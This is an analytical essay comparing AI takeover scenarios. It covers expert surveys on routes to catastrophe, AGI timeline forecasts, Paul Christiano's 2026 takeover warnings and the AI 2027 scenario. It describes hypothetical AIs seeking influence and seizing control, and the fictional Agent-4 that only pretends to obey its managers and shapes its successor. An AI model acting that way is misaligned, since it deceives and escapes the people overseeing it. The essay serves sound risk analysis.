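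Clarke and Martin expect the point of no return to come sooner if an AI's goals are unrelated to making the world look good. Such an AI only has to prevent people from taking back control, whereas an AI that wants the world to look good has to keep it looking good while taking control, which requires great ability.

A follow-up to the typology gives two opposing intuitions about how large a lead one AI would need. The economic intuition is that it would need a substantial share of the world's output or computing power. The historical intuition is that it could start with very little, as Adolf Hitler did. He controlled almost nothing in 1920, yet within about 20 years he had enough power to cause more than ten million deaths, Sotala's threshold for a major strategic advantage. He did so by taking over an existing state, so the example fits an AI that captures institutions better than one that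 must build its own strength.

### A survey from 2020

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, asked specialists to divide probability among such stories. In August 2020 they wrote to 135 researchers at organisations working on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The respondents had to assume that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, then say which scenario was responsible:

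- "Superintelligence": one hostile AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- Part 2 of *What failure looks like*: many AIs learn to seek influence and eventually take it from people.
- Part 1 of *What failure looks like*: AIs pursue easily measured goals, and people permanently lose some influence over the future.
- War between humans, made worse by AI.
- Deliberate misuse of AI.
- Any other scenario.

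The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each named scenario and 20% for "other". The median respondent's total for the three takeover scenarios was 50%.

The researchers disagreed, even though the medians were similar. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it a probability of 70% or more, and 64% of respondents gave at least three of the options 10% or less. They were also unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

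Each figure is the chance of a scenario if an AI-caused catastrophe occurs, not its overall chance of happening. For example, someone who thought such a catastrophe had a 5% chance of occurring, and gave "Superintelligence" 12% of that, would put the scenario's overall chance at 0.6%. According to the discussion under *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, the definition of catastrophe included cases where humanity survives but falls permanently and drastically short of its potential.

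The scenarios also overlap, which Clarke and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. They tried to prevent double counting by excluding from part 1 any case in which "Superintelligence" or part 2 also occurred, so the part 1 figure leaves out any gradual loss of influence that led to one of those scenarios. For example, if dependence on AI made it easier for one system to seize power later, the case counted as "Superintelligence". The survey had no separate option for a collective takeoff through trade.

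Survey results also depend on who responds. People who work on AI safety have usually concluded that the danger is serious. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes an earlier survey, from 2012 to 2014, in which people in speculative fields such as the philosophy of AI put the chance of existential catastrophe at around 20%, while technical AI researchers put it at around 7%. People who thought the subject silly may not have replied.

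The survey is now mainly of historical interest because its respondents answered before ChatGPT existed. 69% of them had already lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence" since entering the field, perhaps because they had come to think other scenarios might happen first. A later survey by AI Impacts reached far more AI researchers but does not help compare routes. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who regretted taking part, complains in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey asked about human extinction without specifying a mechanism.

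### Forecasts of when AI will match professionals

Recent surveys focus more on dates. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the institute's survey held between 20 April and 11 May. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

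The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

The condition makes the dates look earlier than they are. Multiplying the experts' medians gives a rough overall chance of

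0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

by 2050, and 20% by 2039. The chance would not pass 50% until some time between 2050 and 2065.

The question also asks people to predict what the panel will agree on, which may differ from what they believe themselves. According to the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, this kind of wording led to an error in an earlier report from the panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute revised after readers objected.

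Here too, the median hides a lot of disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that differences between experts accounted for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. Almost all the forecasts were for much slower progress than the heads of AI companies imply when they warn of imminent superintelligence.

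The panel has been too cautious, at least on software. In spring 2026, its median forecasts for the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year were between 3 and 4 hours. A model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed, and leading models now often manage tasks of a day or more. This is a reason to expect AGI somewhat earlier than the panel's medians, though progress in software does not show how soon AI will master every other occupation.

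### Christiano's warning

On 9 November 2026, Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September but was speaking only for himself. He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. This is close to what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage.

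His forecasts from that autumn are easy to confuse, because they concern different events and conditions.

| When | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| September | 4% risk within a year and 15% within three | All things considered |
| November, lecture | "High risk" of takeover within three years | Realistic policy responses |
| November, lecture | Something like a coin flip | Developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can |
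| November, interview | 1 in 3 chance, within a year, of superintelligence able to overthrow a government | Nobody slows down |

The September figures come from Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), and thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) reports the last figure. In the lecture, reproduced in 80,000 Hours' *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Christiano said that no quantitative model or comparable past events could supply a number, so any figure is a subjective opinion.

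His argument depends on an intelligence explosion. Once AI fully automates AI research, he thinks six months could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the transformer. In BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he draws a comparison with mathematics, where he says AI achieved more in October than in the previous decade. He thinks machine learning could go the same way. It is messier and needs more computing power, but companies are also investing far more in automating it. The comparison shows how abruptly AI can overtake people in a field, but a mathematical proof needs no training run, so the comparison is little help in judging how much a shortage of compute for experiments would limit AI research.

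Christiano's estimate of a 15% risk of losing control by 2029 is hard to reconcile with the panel's forecast. If the experts see about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, they must see a much smaller chance by 2029. An AI could in principle take over without meeting the panel's definition of AGI, for example if its developer never sold it. But Christiano expects AI that is much better than people at almost everything, so he and the panel mostly disagree about how fast AI will improve.

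Timing may explain part of the difference, because the survey closed before the events of the summer and autumn, including METR's finding that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that Christiano raised his estimate for sustained acceleration from 50% to about two thirds in two months, based on what he called low-confidence data. The panel might also have changed its forecast, though probably by less than 20 years.

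### Why a date does not settle the route

AI could meet the panel's definition in 2032 under any of the three scenarios. One company might have such a system a year before anyone else and use it to improve its own models. Five companies might release comparable systems in the same month, and those systems might then trade mainly with one another. Or banks and ministries might by then be unable to work without earlier, less capable AI.

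The forecast date of AGI is still some evidence of which scenario is likely. If AGI arrives in 2028, few factories will run without people, so a speed explosion would have to come later. Institutions will also have had little time to become dependent on AI. If AGI arrives in 2050, there will have been more than 20 years for power to shift gradually first. Early dates therefore favour an intelligence explosion over the slower routes, but they do not show that one would succeed.

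A forecast of an intelligence explosion may not specify how many AIs would gain power. 80,000 Hours summarises Christiano's fear as an "out-of-control swarm" of AI models, which Sotala would count as one AI only if they shared goals. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) describes Christiano as a longstanding believer in a relatively gradual takeoff. He has clearly become more worried about the near future, but the swarm is compatible with the many comparably powerful systems he always expected.

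A more useful survey would ask how many developers will have comparable systems when AI first automates AI research, and whether large institutions could still operate without AI at that point.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a single route in far more detail. Its period-by-period scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind.

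In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI agents are impressive but unreliable in 2025, and a company called OpenBrain builds the world's largest data centres and uses AI to speed up its own research. According to a summary of the scenario, a superhuman coder, a superhuman AI researcher and superintelligence follow within months of one another in 2027. OpenBrain becomes a corporation of AIs under a shrinking number of human managers. A model called Agent-4 only pretends to obey them and prepares to shape its successor, Agent-5. In the "race" ending, development continues at full speed and the AIs take over. In the "slowdown" ending, people keep control of AI, but co-author Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that these people are fewer than a hundred technology magnates and US officials.

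AI 2027 describes an intelligence explosion in one company, which depends on several assumptions all being true. Skill at coding has to lead to skill at research, and a shortage of chips must not stop AI from speeding up AI research. OpenBrain has to keep its lead, copies of Agent-4 have to share goals that they can pass on to their successors, and the company has to miss or ignore the danger.

At publication, the authors considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median estimates were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the project, and Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

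### Ahead of the story or behind it

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, AI Futures Project's February 2026 assessment of its own scenario, estimated that measurable progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, an event that the scenario places in April 2027, 24 months after publication, would happen in May 2028, 37 months after publication. But the result depends heavily on which measure is used and which forecast it is compared with. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central forecast from the project's model, but 0.66 times the pace of the graph originally published, which contained an error. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion a year against $18 billion.

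In April, *AI 2027 Tracker*, an outside count, classed 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track, 4 as behind, and 22 as still emerging or untestable. The 27 make up 51% of all the predictions but 87% of those with a clear verdict. Readers have also misunderstood the figures. In a discussion at Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's authors had to explain that the pace of progress was 17% slower than predicted, not that AI's boost to research was 17% of the prediction.

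The authors' forecasts have moved both earlier and later. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median date from late 2029 to mid 2028 for AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. Their forecasts hardly changed in the August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

Five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the story's timeline. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

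When a forecast moves this far because of one report, any errors in the report affect the forecast too. If Anthropic's acceleration were at the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution would be a factor of only about 1.24, and the five-month lead could disappear. Even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' model had put the chance of a speedup of 1.7 by November below 4%. Either METR's figure is too high or the model was missing something that Lifland and colleagues have not yet identified.

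Ramez Naam, who thinks the feedback loop is still much too weak, had reached the opposite conclusion in September. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he writes that the real world looks nothing like *AI 2027*. Naam wrote before METR's assessment and looked at how AI performs in practice, whereas Lifland and colleagues looked at the pace of research in one company. Research at Anthropic could be ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario while most of the economy is behind it.

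Predicted events can also happen on time for reasons other than the predicted ones. In AI 2027, training OpenBrain's Agent-1 takes 4 × 10²⁷ operations, at least 40 times as many as Anthropic used for most of its 2026 models. At Anthropic, at least, better algorithms have produced some of the progress that comes from bigger data centres in the story. The predictions that anyone can check so far concern products, revenue and research speed, so they cannot show whether a model like Agent-4 would turn against its developers, or whether it would win.

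Each detail added to a scenario can only make the whole less probable, although names and dates make it more believable to many readers. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalls that the team gave a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular kind of goals the AIs have in *AI 2027*. The whole story cannot be more likely than that, even if every date is right. This limit does not apply to an intelligence explosion in general, because AIs with other goals could still take over.

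A gradual shift of power is harder to tell as a detailed story, because it has no central AI like Agent-4 and no particular month in which control is lost. Readers who judge the two scenarios by how real they feel will probably overrate the likelihood of the fast one. Kokotajlo and colleagues planned to award prizes for the best alternative scenarios, and an equally detailed account of a gradual loss of control would make the comparison fairer.
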